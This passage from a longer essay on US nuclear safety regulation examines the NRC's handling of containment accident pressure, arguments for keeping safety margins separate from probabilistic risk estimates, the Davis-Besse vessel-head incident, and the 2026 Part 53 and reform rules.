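For two power increases, analysts estimated that relying on accident pressure would add less than 1 in a million per year to core damage frequency. The NRC's research office studied another boiling water reactor, and Borchardt reported that the added risk was very small if operators checked for leaks once a month. In that study, a leaking containment led directly to core damage only in a large pipe break.

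A rough calculation shows why such figures are low. Suppose large breaks happen five times in a million years, as in the sump screen trial. No serious leak was found in 217 tests, so the chance of one is at most about 1.4 percent, at 95 percent confidence. If breaks and leaks are unrelated, they coincide at most 7 times in 100 million years.

However, an earthquake could both break a large pipe and open the containment. If a strong enough earthquake struck once in 100,000 years, and one in five such earthquakes did both, they would add 2 in a million per year, nearly 30 times as much. These earthquake numbers are invented, but none of the studies had quantified the risk from earthquakes or fires, which the committee wanted every owner to include. The omission matters because a shared cause can make several barriers fail together.

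### The Commission's decision in 2011

The staff offered the Commission two options. Under both, the staff would resume work on the power increases and apply new guidance on the uncertainty in pump calculations. The second would add a study of whether requiring plants to stop relying on accident pressure would be worth the cost. The staff recommended the first option.

The Commission approved that option by four votes to one, according to the NRC's *Commission Voting Record* (2011). The Commission recorded the decision on 15 March 2011, four days after the Fukushima accident began, but all five commissioners had voted by 4 March.

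Chairman Jaczko dissented, quoting the committee's warning that the practice was "a serious compromise of the independence of the prevention and mitigation functions". He would have allowed an owner to rely on accident pressure if a risk analysis of the plant, covering fires, earthquakes and operator errors, showed that the added risk was small.

Commissioner Apostolakis wrote the opinion that the rest of the majority endorsed. He argued that "Independence of barriers is not degraded", an item in the edition of Regulatory Guide 1.174 then in force, did not mean independence in the strict mathematical sense. He saw the essence of defense in depth as a reasonable balance among preventing core damage, preventing containment failure and limiting the consequences. He accepted that reasonable people could disagree about whether relying on accident pressure preserved that balance.

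Commissioner Magwood voted with the majority but thought the committee had found real gaps. The NRC had never comprehensively assessed how older containments might leak in earthquakes, in fires or after operator errors, and he wanted it to do so.

Both sides were willing to use risk figures. The committee would have accepted the reliance where new equipment was impractical and the calculated increase in risk was small. The staff had favorable figures but saw no legal basis for requiring every owner to produce its own, because owners typically do not file these requests under Regulatory Guide 1.174.

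The new guidance helps reviewers better estimate how much inlet pressure the pumps have beyond what they need. That margin offers little protection against a containment leak if the pressure comes from the containment. In February 2014, NRC staff cited the 2011 decision when they rejected a committee's recommendation to calculate pump inlet pressure realistically, with explicit uncertainties.

### The 2018 revision and the industry's objections

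Apostolakis originated the Commission's 2011 instruction to describe defense in depth in precise language, and the 2018 edition largely follows his reading. The item on independence of barriers became "Maintain multiple fission product barriers". The NRC staff now describes complete independence as a goal that plants might not achieve in every scenario, such as when they rely on accident pressure. Owners should still avoid new dependencies between barriers that significantly increase the likelihood of failure. A reviewer therefore has to judge, partly from a probabilistic risk assessment (PRA), how large the increase is.

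When the NRC staff published a draft in April 2017, the Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade association, objected that the draft's seven "factors" might be "overly prescriptive". The institute pointed out that the Commission had told the staff in 2016 not to develop a formal agency-wide definition of defense in depth or criteria for how much is enough. It suggested calling the factors "considerations", and the staff agreed, according to the NRC's *Response to Public Comments on Draft Regulatory Guide DG-1285*. The change probably makes little practical difference, since the staff still expects owners to address all seven.

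The institute also wanted to delete the seventh item. It called the item "particularly subjective" because nobody had defined the intent of each design criterion. It also said existing regulations already covered the criteria. The staff kept the item, replying that an owner should consider the intent of the criteria as well as comply with the regulations.

Another commenter asked whether small effects on several considerations could add up to a significant loss of defense in depth. The NRC staff replied that they could, and revised the text. Under the published wording, a change passes if it has no significant effect on any single consideration "or" no significant effect on all seven together. Taken literally, this requires an owner to meet only one of the two conditions, but the staff's reply implies that the owner has to meet both.

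## Arguments for and against keeping margins separate from the risk estimate

NRC staff had favorable risk figures for plants that relied on containment accident pressure, but none of the studies behind those figures had quantified the risk from earthquakes or fires. Every PRA has gaps of some sort, and the general argument for a separate margin requirement starts from them:

1. A risk figure counts only the failures in its model.
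2. Omitted failures can add more risk than an acceptable figure shows, and nobody can calculate how much.
3. Margins and extra layers protect against some omitted failures.
4. An acceptable risk figure therefore does not show that a margin or a layer is unnecessary.

### Failures outside the model

Doubt about a known failure rate widens the range of a PRA's result, but a failure that nobody thought of does not. Fauriat (2026), in *The frame problem in quantitative practice*, makes the same point about quantitative work in general, that an omitted condition does not widen the error bars because "it does not appear at all". (He discloses that a language model wrote the article's prose under his direction.) One of his examples is the space shuttle Challenger, where the engineers' analysis of the rubber seals gave too little weight to how the seals would behave on a launch day colder than any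 they had data for.

Some omissions from risk estimates are well known. *The Role of Defense in Depth in a Risk-Informed Regulatory System* (1999), a letter from the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards to the NRC's chairman, reports that fire PRAs at the time estimated how often fires would damage the cables of safety systems but ignored smoke. The committee suggested that regulators might require barriers against smoke, since no risk figure could show how much protection a plant needed.

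Tom Kress, a member of the committee, had been more optimistic about PRA in 1997. According to the NRC's history of defense in depth, he believed that a PRA reflects every layer of defense. Better construction lowers the frequency with which accidents begin, safety systems lower CDF, and evacuation plans lower the number of deaths. If he was right, a separate requirement counts the same protection twice. But a PRA credits a layer, such as the containment sprays, only for its effect on the accidents that the PRA models.

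### How much a modeling error can add

An expert's calculation gives the probability of an accident on the assumption that the expert's argument is sound. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, express this with a standard formula from probability theory. If X is the accident and A means that the argument is sound, then:

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

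A risk study supplies only P(X | A), the probability of X if A is true. The second half of the formula, the error term, covers the possibility that the study is wrong.

Suppose a PRA puts the yearly chance of a large release at 1 in 10 million. Suppose also that there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the PRA is badly wrong, in which case the yearly chance is 1 in 100.

| | PRA is sound | PRA is badly wrong |
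|---|---|---|
| Chance of this | 999 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Yearly chance of a release in this case | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 100 |
| Contribution to the total | About 1 in 10 million | 1 in 100,000 |

The total is just over 1 in 100,000, about a hundred times the PRA's figure, and 99 percent of it comes from the right-hand column.

A 1 in 1,000 chance of serious error is plausible. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. They also discuss a safety study of a particle collider at Brookhaven National Laboratory that put the chance of creating a dangerous form of matter below 2 in a billion per year. The study's argument needed about 30 steps. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the whole argument would have a 0.3 percent chance of being unsound,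 which is far larger than the risk it was meant to rule out.

Tegmark and Bostrom found a flaw in the study after the collider had been running for five years. The study's argument relied partly on the Earth having survived natural collisions of the same kind, but anyone alive to make the argument would observe that the Earth had survived, however dangerous the collisions were. The flaw was harmless, since their corrected estimate was even lower, below 1 in a trillion per year. The Castle Bravo nuclear test of 1954 was a much worse case. Its designers expected a yield of 4 to 8 megatons because their model neglected the contribution of lithium-7, but the actual yield was 15 megatons and the fallout killed a Japanese fisherman.

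One objection is that a flawed study could overstate the risk as easily as understate it. Ord and colleagues agree for moderate probabilities. But when the calculated figure is close to zero, the true risk could be much higher and only slightly lower. The argument is therefore strongest for very small figures. An error term of 10 in a million would raise the hypothetical plant's CDF from 60 to about 70 in a million per year, a smaller change than many ordinary corrections to a PRA.

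The error term is also extremely hard to estimate. If the chance of a bad PRA were 1 in 100, and the chance of a release in that case 1 in 10, the term would be 1 in 1,000. If those chances were 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000, it would be 1 in 10 million. Ord and colleagues consider the chance of disaster given a flawed argument the hardest part of the formula to estimate. Their formula thus supports both parts of the second premise, because it shows that errors can outweigh the PRA's figure but not by how much.

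Operating experience narrows the range somewhat. If a hundred reactors shared a flaw that gave each a 1 in 100 chance of a release every year, about one release would occur each year, and engineers would soon find the cause. The table's figure of 1 in 100 is therefore easier to defend for a new design, or for a flaw found at only one plant, than for a large fleet with a long record.

The formula can also account for doubt about the formula itself. Suppose there is a 90 percent chance that Ord and colleagues are mistaken and that regulators should take the PRA's figure at face value. The estimate is then 0.9 × 1 in 10 million plus 0.1 × 1 in 100,000, or about 1 in 900,000, still eleven times the PRA's figure.

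### A stricter guideline instead of a margin

If unknown failures make plants more dangerous than calculated, a regulator could tighten the risk guideline and drop the separate margin requirement. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards proposed something similar in 1999. Under its proposal, regulators would limit the uncertainty that a probabilistic risk assessment can quantify, and would set the limit low enough to allow for uncertainty that the assessment cannot quantify.

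A stricter guideline works well when the error is proportional to the calculated risk. If the true risk is always ten times the calculated risk, a guideline ten times stricter corrects for it exactly. It works poorly for omitted accidents, because their risk does not shrink when the calculated risk does. Under the formula, the total risk can never be lower than the error term. In the worked case, cutting the calculated risk from 1 in 10 million to 1 in 100 million reduces the total by less than 1 percent. The owner might achieve that cut by installing a third diesel generator, which would not help in an omitted accident unrelated to the power supply.

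Some published risk estimates are so small that reducing them further would be pointless. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) recounts that the physicist Michelangelo Mangano referred to probabilities of less than 1 in 10⁴⁰ at a conference on catastrophic risks. Even a one in a trillion chance of a mistake in the reasoning behind such an estimate would be far larger.

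A regulator could instead try to reduce the error term by asking for a second, independent analysis. Ord and colleagues praise a 2008 study of whether the Large Hadron Collider could create dangerous black holes because it relied on more than one line of reasoning. Its first argument was that such black holes would decay, and its second was that any that did not could not lose their electric charge. Its third was that even stable, uncharged black holes would either grow too slowly to matter or already have destroyed dense stars that astronomers still observe.

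If two PRAs each had a 1 in 1,000 chance of being badly wrong, and their errors were independent, both would be wrong one time in a million. The error term in the worked case would fall from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 100 million, well below the calculated figure. But analysts tend to share data, methods and training. If a tenth of the errors affected both PRAs, the error term would be about 1 in a million, ten times the calculated figure. Shared errors can weaken a pair of analyses just as common-cause failures weaken a pair of diesels. A second analysis is still worth having, and it may do more good than a larger margin if the two differ in these respects.

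### Which failures a margin covers

In the formula, a margin lowers the chance that an accident happens if the model is wrong. Suppose retiring some containment sprays would raise this chance from 1 in 100 to 1 in 50. The calculated risk might hardly change, but the total risk would double to about 1 in 50,000.

Hansson (2006), in *Safe Design*, lists five sources of failure for which engineers use safety factors to compensate:

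- loads higher than foreseen
- materials worse than foreseen
- an imperfect theory of how the structure fails
- unknown ways of failing
- human error, for example in the design

Engineers can often express variation in loads and materials as probabilities. Hansson argues that they cannot readily do so for three other sources of failure, which are mostly errors in theory or in how people apply it.

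However, a margin protects only against errors in the variable it applies to. Hansson notes that a safety factor is typically meant to guard against one particular failure mechanism, such as permanent bending or fatigue. A beam twice as strong as it needs to be can hold if the load was underestimated by 40 percent, but not if the crew leaves out the bolts. Thorburn and MacArthur, two engineers writing about the European structural codes, warned that too much emphasis on safety factors "disguises the real risk of failure", which in their view is gross error in design or construction.

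Preparing for every foreseen condition can make a system worse at coping with unforeseen ones. *Risk Analysis in Robust Control* (2007) makes this case for automatic controllers, which engineers often design to work under the worst conditions in their model. In an invented example, conditions fall outside the model 1 percent of the time. A worst-case controller never fails inside the model but fails half the time outside it, so it fails 0.5 percent of the time overall. A controller designed to accept a 0.1 percent failure rate inside the model might fail only 10 percent of the time outside it, or about 0.2 percent overall. A thicker containment wall is unlikely to have a comparable drawback. But a regulator should not assume that more caution about known conditions always brings more protection against unknown ones, for much the same reason that combining pessimistic assumptions does not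 always give a pessimistic result.

The third premise is only that margins and layers cover *some* omitted failures, so these examples do not refute it, but they do limit how a regulator can use it. Anyone who wants to keep a particular margin should be able to describe a plausible way it would help if the model were wrong. Ord and colleagues make a related point about the objection that their reasoning would forbid even dropping a pencil, since nobody can prove that doing so is harmless. They reply that *not* dropping the pencil seems just as likely to cause a disaster, so the unknown risks cancel out. A containment limit is different because a stronger or less heavily loaded containment would help in many accidents, and it is hard to think of one in which it would do harm.

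The narrowness of each margin is also a reason to combine it with other protections. *Principles of engineering safety* (Möller and Hansson, 2008) sorts 24 principles from the safety engineering literature into four groups. Safety reserves, such as safety factors, are only one. The others are inherently safe design (which removes a hazard altogether), designs that fail safely, and procedural safeguards. In Sweden's planned repository for nuclear waste, for instance, a copper canister sits in a layer of clay, deep in rock chosen to slow the spread of any leak. Hansson writes that the whole series of barriers would be unnecessary by the usual standards of PRA. But if the canister fails for a reason missing from the calculations, the clay and rock may still hold the waste.

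### Structuralists and rationalists

The committee wrote its 1999 letter partly out of frustration with "seemingly arbitrary appeals to defense in depth" that had blocked or delayed changes supported by risk analysis. For example, regulators had been reluctant to set new leakage limits for steam generator tubes because the tubes form part of a barrier, and had put off rules for digital control systems. The complaint is serious because, if anyone can defend any requirement by mentioning unknown accidents, regulators can never remove one that has outlived its purpose.

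In a paper attached to the letter, Sorensen, Apostolakis, Kress and Powers traced such disputes to two views of defense in depth. Structuralists repeatedly ask, "What if this barrier or safety feature fails?" and require some protection in case it does. They would require a containment and evacuation plans even if core damage seemed very improbable. Rationalists begin with numerical targets, check them with a PRA, and then add protection to compensate for ways the PRA might be wrong. They turn to engineering judgement only when analysis can go no further.

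The NRC had always followed the structuralist view, and the four authors thought that it had served safety well but led to some excessive requirements. Engineers following it had also missed some serious accidents, such as a break that lets coolant escape through a connection between the reactor's high-pressure system and weaker piping. They recognized that this accident was significant only after they had developed PRA. The rationalist view could lead to too few requirements. The committee conceded that a plant might conceivably meet its LERF target with no containment.

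They proposed a pragmatic compromise for the time being, but expected rationalism to provide the better foundation once PRAs could adequately treat most of the important phenomena. Regulators would apply the structuralist view at the top level, with separate goals for preventing core damage and for containing it, so that a plant could not rely on prevention alone. Below that, they would follow the rationalist view and add protection only where the PRA was uncertain or incomplete.

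It is hard to see how analysts would know when a PRA covers nearly everything important, because they would need to know what it leaves out. Fauriat argues that analysts cannot use an analysis to check their choice of what to consider, because every check relies on the same choice. A rationalist could answer that a long record without surprises is evidence too. The committee took roughly this position in a May 2000 letter, described in the NRC's history. It judged that industrial and medical uses of nuclear materials needed only minimal defense in depth, because they had produced enough accident data to keep the uncertainty small. It judged that waste repositories, which have to work for a very long time, needed multiple barriers because the uncertainties were large.

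Both views are compatible with requiring a margin even when the risk estimate is acceptable, but they differ over the burden of proof. A structuralist keeps a barrier unless there is a good reason to remove it, while the committee wanted each protective measure to be justified as necessary and sufficient, as quantitatively as possible. Sorensen and colleagues admitted that neither view includes a reliable way to tell when a plant has enough protection. Fleming and Silady later reviewed the competing definitions of defense in depth in *A Risk Informed Defense-in-Depth Framework For Existing and Advanced Reactors* and proposed a more general one for any type of reactor. A common definition would at least make it easier to tell a sound appeal to defense in depth from an arbitrary one.

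### Safety factors and probabilistic design

Structural engineers and philosophers have also debated whether failure probabilities should replace safety factors. *Safety, Reliability and Structural Design* presents the probabilists' case. It treats load and strength as quantities that vary, and calls the probability of failure the "only rational quantitative measure" of safety. On this view, a single value of the safety factor has no engineering significance except as an average or similar summary of a distribution. For example, the two pressure vessels described earlier have equal safety factors but very different chances of bursting.

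Fixed rules can also give very uneven protection. In *Probabilistic Design of Sea Defences*, Bakker and Vrijling examined Dutch guidelines for dikes and dunes, and their illustrative calculations showed failure probabilities that differed by a factor of 1,000. *Certifiable Risk-Based Engineering Design Optimization* (2021) repeated the complaint that safety factors typically make designs too conservative, and added that badly chosen ones can make designs unreliable.

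Hansson first replies that engineers often have too few measurements to tell which standard distribution a material's strength follows. The possible distributions agree closely for typical samples but can differ widely for exceptionally weak ones, which are the samples that break. A calculated failure probability can therefore depend heavily on an arbitrary choice of distribution. *Structural reliability codes for probabilistic design*, which favors a standard probabilistic code, concedes that two almost equally justifiable codes can imply costs of failure that differ by several orders of magnitude. Bakker and Vrijling also cautioned that the probabilistic approach to sea defenses was not yet operational, so their factor of 1,000 is better evidence that the guidelines are uneven than of how uneven they are.

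Hansson also doubts that a calculation could be accurately adjusted for the chance that it is wrong. Ord and colleagues' formula includes this chance, and its user must supply the value from outside the calculation, usually as a guess. The formula is useful for showing that the error term could matter, but an engineer can't rely on it to design a bridge to a failure probability of exactly 1 in a million.

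Doorn and Hansson, in *Should probabilistic design replace safety factors?*, conclude that engineers need both methods. They consider PRA particularly useful for setting priorities and comparing the effects of safety measures, but find that uncertainty limits what it can do in most applications. Vrouwenvelder, in *Reliability based structural design*, observes that a full probabilistic analysis should in principle account for every uncertainty, yet engineers still add other concepts, such as designing structures to be robust. Holmberg and Knochenhauer find numerical safety goals for nuclear plants valuable for interpreting PRA results, but report that regulators usually avoid applying them strictly.

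### Choosing the size

A regulator may agree that an acceptable CDF does not entitle an owner to ignore the containment's pressure limit, but it still has to decide whether that limit should be 300, 325 or 340 kilopascals, and it seems to need a probability for that. Hellström (2018), in *What is Risk and What is Safety?*, points out that deterministic safety analyses already use probabilities, such as the frequencies of the events that a plant must survive. If margins depend on probabilities anyway, a separate margin requirement may look like a second, lower-quality risk assessment.

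Clausen and Cantwell, in *Reasoning with Safety Factor Rules*, examine the rule that a driver should stay three seconds behind the car in front. The rule reflects knowledge of reaction times and brakes, and a judgement about how much delay a safer journey is worth, but it includes no explicit probability. Two seconds would leave too little time for slow reactions, and four would be more than most drivers need. Similarly, toxicologists often take a dose that had no observed harmful effect on animals, divide it by 10 because humans may be more sensitive, and divide it by 10 again because some people are more sensitive than others. Both factors are round numbers, but toxicologists adjust them when they have better evidence.

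The objection is right that choosing a sensible margin requires some idea of what is likely, but it requires much less information than a PRA does. The three-second rule does not depend on an estimate of how often cars crash. In the containment example, the owner justified a limit of 325 kilopascals by comparing the calculation with experiments, and did not need to know how often large pipes break, so the case for that limit would be no weaker if the PRA's accident frequencies turned out to be wrong by a factor of 100.

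Even good information rarely points to a single value. Galambos, writing about steel structures, explains that safety factors evolved from past successes and failures and from research. After the North Sea flood of 1953, the Dutch government's Delta Commission had to set a standard for sea defenses. According to PBL, the Dutch environmental assessment agency, the commission calculated that the sea at Hoek van Holland would have reached 5 meters above the standard level, instead of 3.85, if every contributing factor had been at its worst that night. It estimated the yearly chance of such a level at 1 in 10,000. It also weighed the cost of stronger defenses against the losses from a flood, and calculated that the yearly chance of flooding all of central Holland should ideally be below 8 in a million. Because that calculation was so uncertain, the commission did not adopt its result as the standard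 and recommended 1 in 10,000 instead.

In its letter of May 2000, the advisory committee also said that how good each protective measure should be is largely a value judgement, and so a matter of policy. A regulator can still reject 340 kilopascals because it leaves too little room for known errors in the calculation, but it may have to decide how cautious to be when choosing between 300 and 325.

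### The cost of unused protection

Margins cost money, and the same money might save more lives elsewhere. *Safety-Critical Protective Systems and Margins of Safety* (2020) notes that engineers rarely install the most reliable protection they can think of, because of its cost. The paper starts from expected utility theory, which recommends the option with the best average outcome, and uses it to relate margins to the information engineers have. On this view, an owner should buy extra margin only as long as it does more good than the next best use of the money.

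Hansson answers with a thought experiment about lifeboats. The Titanic carried lifeboats for only about half the people on board because its builders believed its watertight compartments made it unsinkable. Suppose a shipbuilder presents a convincing design for a truly unsinkable ship. According to a PRA, the chance of sinking is extremely low, and according to an economic analysis, lifeboats would cost more than $1 billion for each life they were expected to save. Hansson argues that a good engineer should install the lifeboats anyway, because the calculations may be wrong and an error could be disastrous.

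By the formula, his answer depends on how far the true chance of sinking exceeds the calculated one. If it is a hundred times higher, as in the earlier worked case, the cost per life falls from $1,000 million to $10 million, and the lifeboats might be worth buying. If it is only twice as high, the cost is $500 million, and the money would almost certainly save more lives elsewhere. Nobody knows which multiple is right. The thought experiment is convincing largely because lifeboats are cheap compared with a ship and would help in nearly any sinking, whatever the cause. An expensive margin that covers only one unlikely mechanism is much harder to justify.

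Cost is therefore a legitimate reason to reduce a margin, and sometimes to give it up, as long as the owner also counts the margin's benefits beyond the accidents that the PRA includes. The argument supports a separate condition that an owner should have to justify a loss of margin on grounds other than the risk figure, but it does not establish how large the margin should be. In the power increase described earlier, it explains why a very small rise in CDF did not entitle the owner to exceed the pressure limit, but it gives no reason to prefer a limit of 300 kilopascals to a well-supported limit of 325.

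## Who may relax a margin, and on what grounds

The margin requirement is independent of the risk figure, but the margins can change. For example, the hypothetical plant's pressure limit could go from 300 to 325 kilopascals with suitable evidence. Owners and regulators relax margins regularly, so it matters what counts as evidence and who judges it.

Under Regulatory Guide 1.174, an owner who wants a change must justify it, and the NRC staff expects the owner to consider the original reason for each requirement the change would affect. A gap of 50 kilopascals that looks wasteful today may exist because the designers could not test the containment's seals at full pressure. The owner has a good argument for a smaller gap if later tests have resolved that uncertainty, but the reason for the gap still holds if nobody has run them.

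### Three ways to relax a margin

An owner can leave a limit alone and recalculate the result that has to stay below it. The simplest case relies on measuring reactor power more accurately. Instruments cannot measure power exactly, so US owners traditionally analyzed a loss of coolant at 102 percent of licensed power, in case the true power was 2 percent higher than the reading. An owner who installs meters accurate to about 0.5 percent can ask to raise the licensed power by about 1.5 percent, because the analysis at 102 percent of the old licensed power still covers the plant. Regulators call this a measurement uncertainty recapture uprate. The owner gives up margin that covered a measurement error the new meters have mostly removed.

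A new computer model is harder to check than a new meter. A 1999 rule generally requires an owner to get approval before departing from a calculation method described in its safety analysis report. The NRC explains in its July 2026 proposal that the Commission wanted to oversee the margins and pessimistic assumptions behind each license, and to allow owners "only a small degree of flexibility in methods" when the new results were less cautious. Otherwise an owner with a calculated peak of 309 kilopascals could try different models until one gave 299.

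A low core damage frequency does not help the owner here, because how often pipes break does not affect whether a model correctly predicts the resulting pressure. The core damage frequency can help reviewers decide how closely to examine the model, since an error matters more in an accident that contributes heavily to risk.

The owner can also keep the calculation and ask for a different criterion, such as the 325-kilopascal limit. Since 1971, owners have also been able to propose alternatives to the engineering codes that the NRC has written into its regulations. They can do so on the grounds that either the alternative provides an acceptable level of quality and safety, or complying with the code would cause hardship or unusual difficulty without a compensating gain in quality and safety.

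An owner may cite cost under the hardship ground. Suppose a code requires regular inspection of a weld that workers can reach only by cutting out sound pipe. The owner might use its PRA to argue that the weld contributes almost nothing to CDF, so the inspection is not worth the trouble. But the failure rate in the PRA probably comes from inspected welds, and a weld left uninspected for twenty years might fail more often. The owner would also need some evidence about uninspected welds.

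If a regulation sets the limit, the owner can ask the NRC for an exemption under 10 CFR 50.12. The NRC may grant an exemption that is lawful, creates no undue risk to public health and safety, and is consistent with the common defense and security. The owner also has to show special circumstances, for example that the rule would not serve its purpose at that plant or would cost the owner far more than the NRC expected when adopting it.

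A favorable risk figure is useful evidence that an exemption creates no undue risk. It may also help show that a rule does not serve its purpose if that purpose was to reduce a risk the PRA models, but it is weak evidence if the purpose was to protect against accidents analysts cannot foresee. An owner granted an exemption would still have to justify the size of the plant's margin under the guide.

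### Which requirements are binding

An owner does not have to follow Regulatory Guide 1.174. The NRC describes its regulatory guides as methods the staff considers acceptable, and an owner may use another method that gives the Commission a basis for the findings it must make. An owner who supports a request entirely with traditional engineering may never have to discuss the guide's five principles, as with most requests to rely on containment accident pressure.

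A different approach can take longer, though. For example, the staff warns that using an approach to PRA quality that it has not endorsed may lead to a broader review or a lower priority.

Two regulations from 2004 make margins and defense in depth legally binding for particular purposes. Under 10 CFR 50.69, an owner may sort equipment by its importance to safety and drop some special requirements, such as extra testing and documentation, for equipment that matters little. Paragraph (c) requires the sorting process to maintain defense in depth. For safety-related equipment ranked as less important, it also requires evaluations that give reasonable confidence both that sufficient safety margins remain and that any increases in core damage frequency (CDF) and large early release frequency (LERF) are small, so showing only that the increases are small does not satisfy the rule.

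Under 10 CFR 50.48(c), nuclear plant owners may replace the NRC's older fire protection rules with a standard from the National Fire Protection Association. To use performance-based methods for the standard's basic requirements, an owner must apply for a license amendment. The NRC may approve the request only if the plant would still meet the standard's safety goals, keep its safety margins, and keep several layers of fire protection, from preventing fires to shutting the reactor down safely after one.

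Both regulations are binding, unlike the guide, so an owner who does not meet one of them needs an exemption or a change in the rule. But neither regulation states how much margin is sufficient, so reviewers have to use the same kind of judgement as they do under the guide.

### Changes that owners approve themselves

Owners make many changes without asking the NRC, because 10 CFR 50.59 requires approval only if a change meets one of several criteria. One criterion covers any change that would exceed or alter a design basis limit for a barrier such as the fuel cladding or the containment. An owner therefore cannot raise such a limit without NRC approval, whatever its reasons.

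Some owners have NRC-approved programs under which they use a PRA to approve their own changes, within set guidelines. In these programs, the approximate boundaries described earlier become strict limits. If a request to the NRC shows a CDF increase of 1.1 in a million, the staff may accept that the analysts were pessimistic and treat the increase as very small. Under Regulatory Guide 1.174, however, an owner approving its own change should not consider a guideline met if its figure exceeds it, even if its analysis was pessimistic. The owner may still send the change to the NRC with further information.

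The line is presumably sharp because the owner saves money when a change goes ahead, and nobody outside the company would check its argument that a calculated 1.1 is really below the limit of 1. Sometimes a harmless change will go to the NRC because a PRA with pessimistic assumptions overstated the risk. The extra review seems justified because it leaves the discretion with the NRC, which does not profit from the answer.

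### Davis-Besse, 2001 to 2002

A regulator with discretion can also make a bad decision. In 2001, inspections at another US plant revealed cracks in tubes that pass through the lid of the reactor vessel. A tube that cracked all the way around could shoot out, and coolant would escape through the hole. The NRC asked the owners of the most vulnerable plants to inspect their tubes by 31 December 2001. FirstEnergy, which owned the Davis-Besse plant on Lake Erie in Ohio, wanted to wait for a refueling shutdown planned for spring 2002. NRC staff drafted an order to shut the plant down, but agreed to let it run until 16 February 2002.

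The plant shut down that day. According to an NRC inspection report, scheduled inspections of the tubes led to the discovery of significant damage to the vessel head. CBS News reported that boric acid, which operators add to the cooling water, had leaked out and eaten almost all the way through six inches of steel. Only a stainless steel liner three-sixteenths of an inch thick still held the pressure at that spot. NIRS, a group that campaigns against nuclear power, reports that the liner had bulged under more than 2,000 pounds per square inch. The plant did not produce electricity again until March 2004.

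Congress's audit agency, now the Government Accountability Office, investigated. Its report *Nuclear Regulation* (2004) called the damage the most serious safety issue the US commercial nuclear industry had faced since Three Mile Island.

The NRC had no guidance on when to shut a plant down, so the staff used its guidance on license changes. GAO found that the staff did not always follow this guidance and generally did not document how they applied it. GAO judged the staff's risk estimate to be flawed and too low, and noted that even this estimate exceeded the levels the NRC generally accepts. Three engineering consultants hired by GAO concluded that the NRC's reasons for the delay "lacked credibility", CBS News reported. The records were so poor that the consultants could not judge whether the decision was reasonable.

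Even an accurate estimate would have been open to interpretation, because the risk guidelines are yearly figures and the delay lasted 47 days. Suppose, hypothetically, that cracked tubes added 30 in a million per year to CDF, three times the largest increase the staff would normally consider. Over 47 days, the added chance of core damage is only about 4 in a million. A regulator can reasonably treat a short exposure as less serious than a permanent one, but it should decide which measure to use before it sees the result.

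The five principles raise difficulties with the delay even when applied only to what the NRC could have known in late 2001:

| Principle | Difficulty |
|---|---|
| 1. Regulations | The license did not allow the plant to run with a leaking coolant boundary, and ruling out a leak required an inspection |
| 2. Defense in depth | A broken tube would open one barrier and leave the public dependent on emergency cooling and the containment |
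| 3. Safety margins | Nobody knew how much strength the tubes had left |
| 4. Small risk increase | The staff's own estimate exceeded the levels the NRC generally accepts |
| 5. Monitoring | The best way to monitor the tubes was the inspection that FirstEnergy wanted to postpone |

According to NIRS, which cites an NRC task force, the license condition on leaks required the plant to begin shutting down within six hours of determining that the reactor was leaking. Nobody was likely to determine this without an inspection, so postponing the inspection also postponed the duty to shut down.

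Davis-Besse supports the argument that risk estimates omit important failures. The staff worried about tubes breaking, and the people who made the decision did not know about the hole in the steel around the tubes. But the risk figure was also unfavorable, and the staff used their discretion to accept the delay anyway, so the case does not show a favorable figure overriding concern about a margin. A separate margin requirement does little good if regulators apply it just as loosely.

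The delay itself mattered less than it seems to in hindsight. A hole that deep probably took years to form, so an inspection in December would have found nearly the same damage. The larger failure came earlier. GAO found that NRC inspectors knew of signs of leaking tubes and corrosion but did not recognize their importance or fully pass on what they knew. The NRC (2004) objected that a draft of GAO's report gave an unbalanced account of the NRC's actions.

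The harm a rupture at Davis-Besse would have done is also uncertain. In a 2002 report by Ideastream Public Media, NRC spokesman Jan Strassma said the emergency systems could have kept the reactor cool, though this would have been a significant challenge. David Lochbaum of the Union of Concerned Scientists replied that, by the NRC's own account, those systems would not work at 82 percent of US plants.

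The decision was still weak on the information available at the time. The NRC was being asked to trust the strength of a barrier that workers could examine directly if the plant shut down a few weeks earlier. When an owner can measure a margin, a regulator has little reason to accept an estimate instead.

### New reactors under Part 53

The NRC wrote its older licensing rules mainly for water-cooled reactors. In March 2026 it published Part 53, an alternative for any type of commercial reactor, which took effect on 29 April (NRC, *Risk-Informed, Technology-Inclusive Regulatory Framework for Advanced Reactors*, 2026). Part 53 is optional, and the older rules remain in force (Morgan Lewis, *NRC Launches Fresh Licensing Framework for New Reactors*, 2026).

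Part 53 gives applicants more flexibility than the older rules in how they show that a reactor is safe. Breakthrough Institute's *Part 53* notes that applicants may use a PRA, another systematic method or a combination. Whichever they use, they must identify what could go wrong and show that the design performs its safety functions "with sufficient margin".

The regulation is firmer on defense in depth, which it defines as two or more independent and redundant layers, so that the plant does not rely exclusively on any one layer, "no matter how robust" (text as published by CustomsMobile). Regulatory Guide 1.174 sets no minimum number of layers. Under the regulation's definition, the plant described earlier, with a single barrier three times as strong as needed, would not qualify, whatever its CDF.

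Lexaris' *10 CFR Part 53* lists general safety requirements that include a section on defense in depth but none on safety margins. An applicant's duty to show sufficient margin therefore depends more on how reviewers read the requirements for particular accidents and safety functions. Part 53 also has a section on exemptions, so even the defense-in-depth requirement is not absolute.

### The reform ordered in May 2025

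The final rules that the NRC issued in October and November 2026 under President Trump's order mostly concern procedure. The agency called one of them its first major change to reactor regulations under the order. This rule lets applicants for commercial licenses reuse test data from military and Energy Department reactor projects, according to FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD data*. After some commenters worried about lower safety standards, the NRC added text confirming that applicants must still meet all its requirements.

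Another rule sets deadlines for hearings in which opponents contest a license. National Law Review's *Navigating Nuclear* (2026) reports that measurement uncertainty recapture uprates will go on the fastest of three tracks, which is reasonable for a change that rests on better meters. The same track will handle "stretch" uprates, which raise power further, up to what the plant's existing design can support. Those use up more of the margin below a plant's limits, and opponents will have less time to question the calculations.

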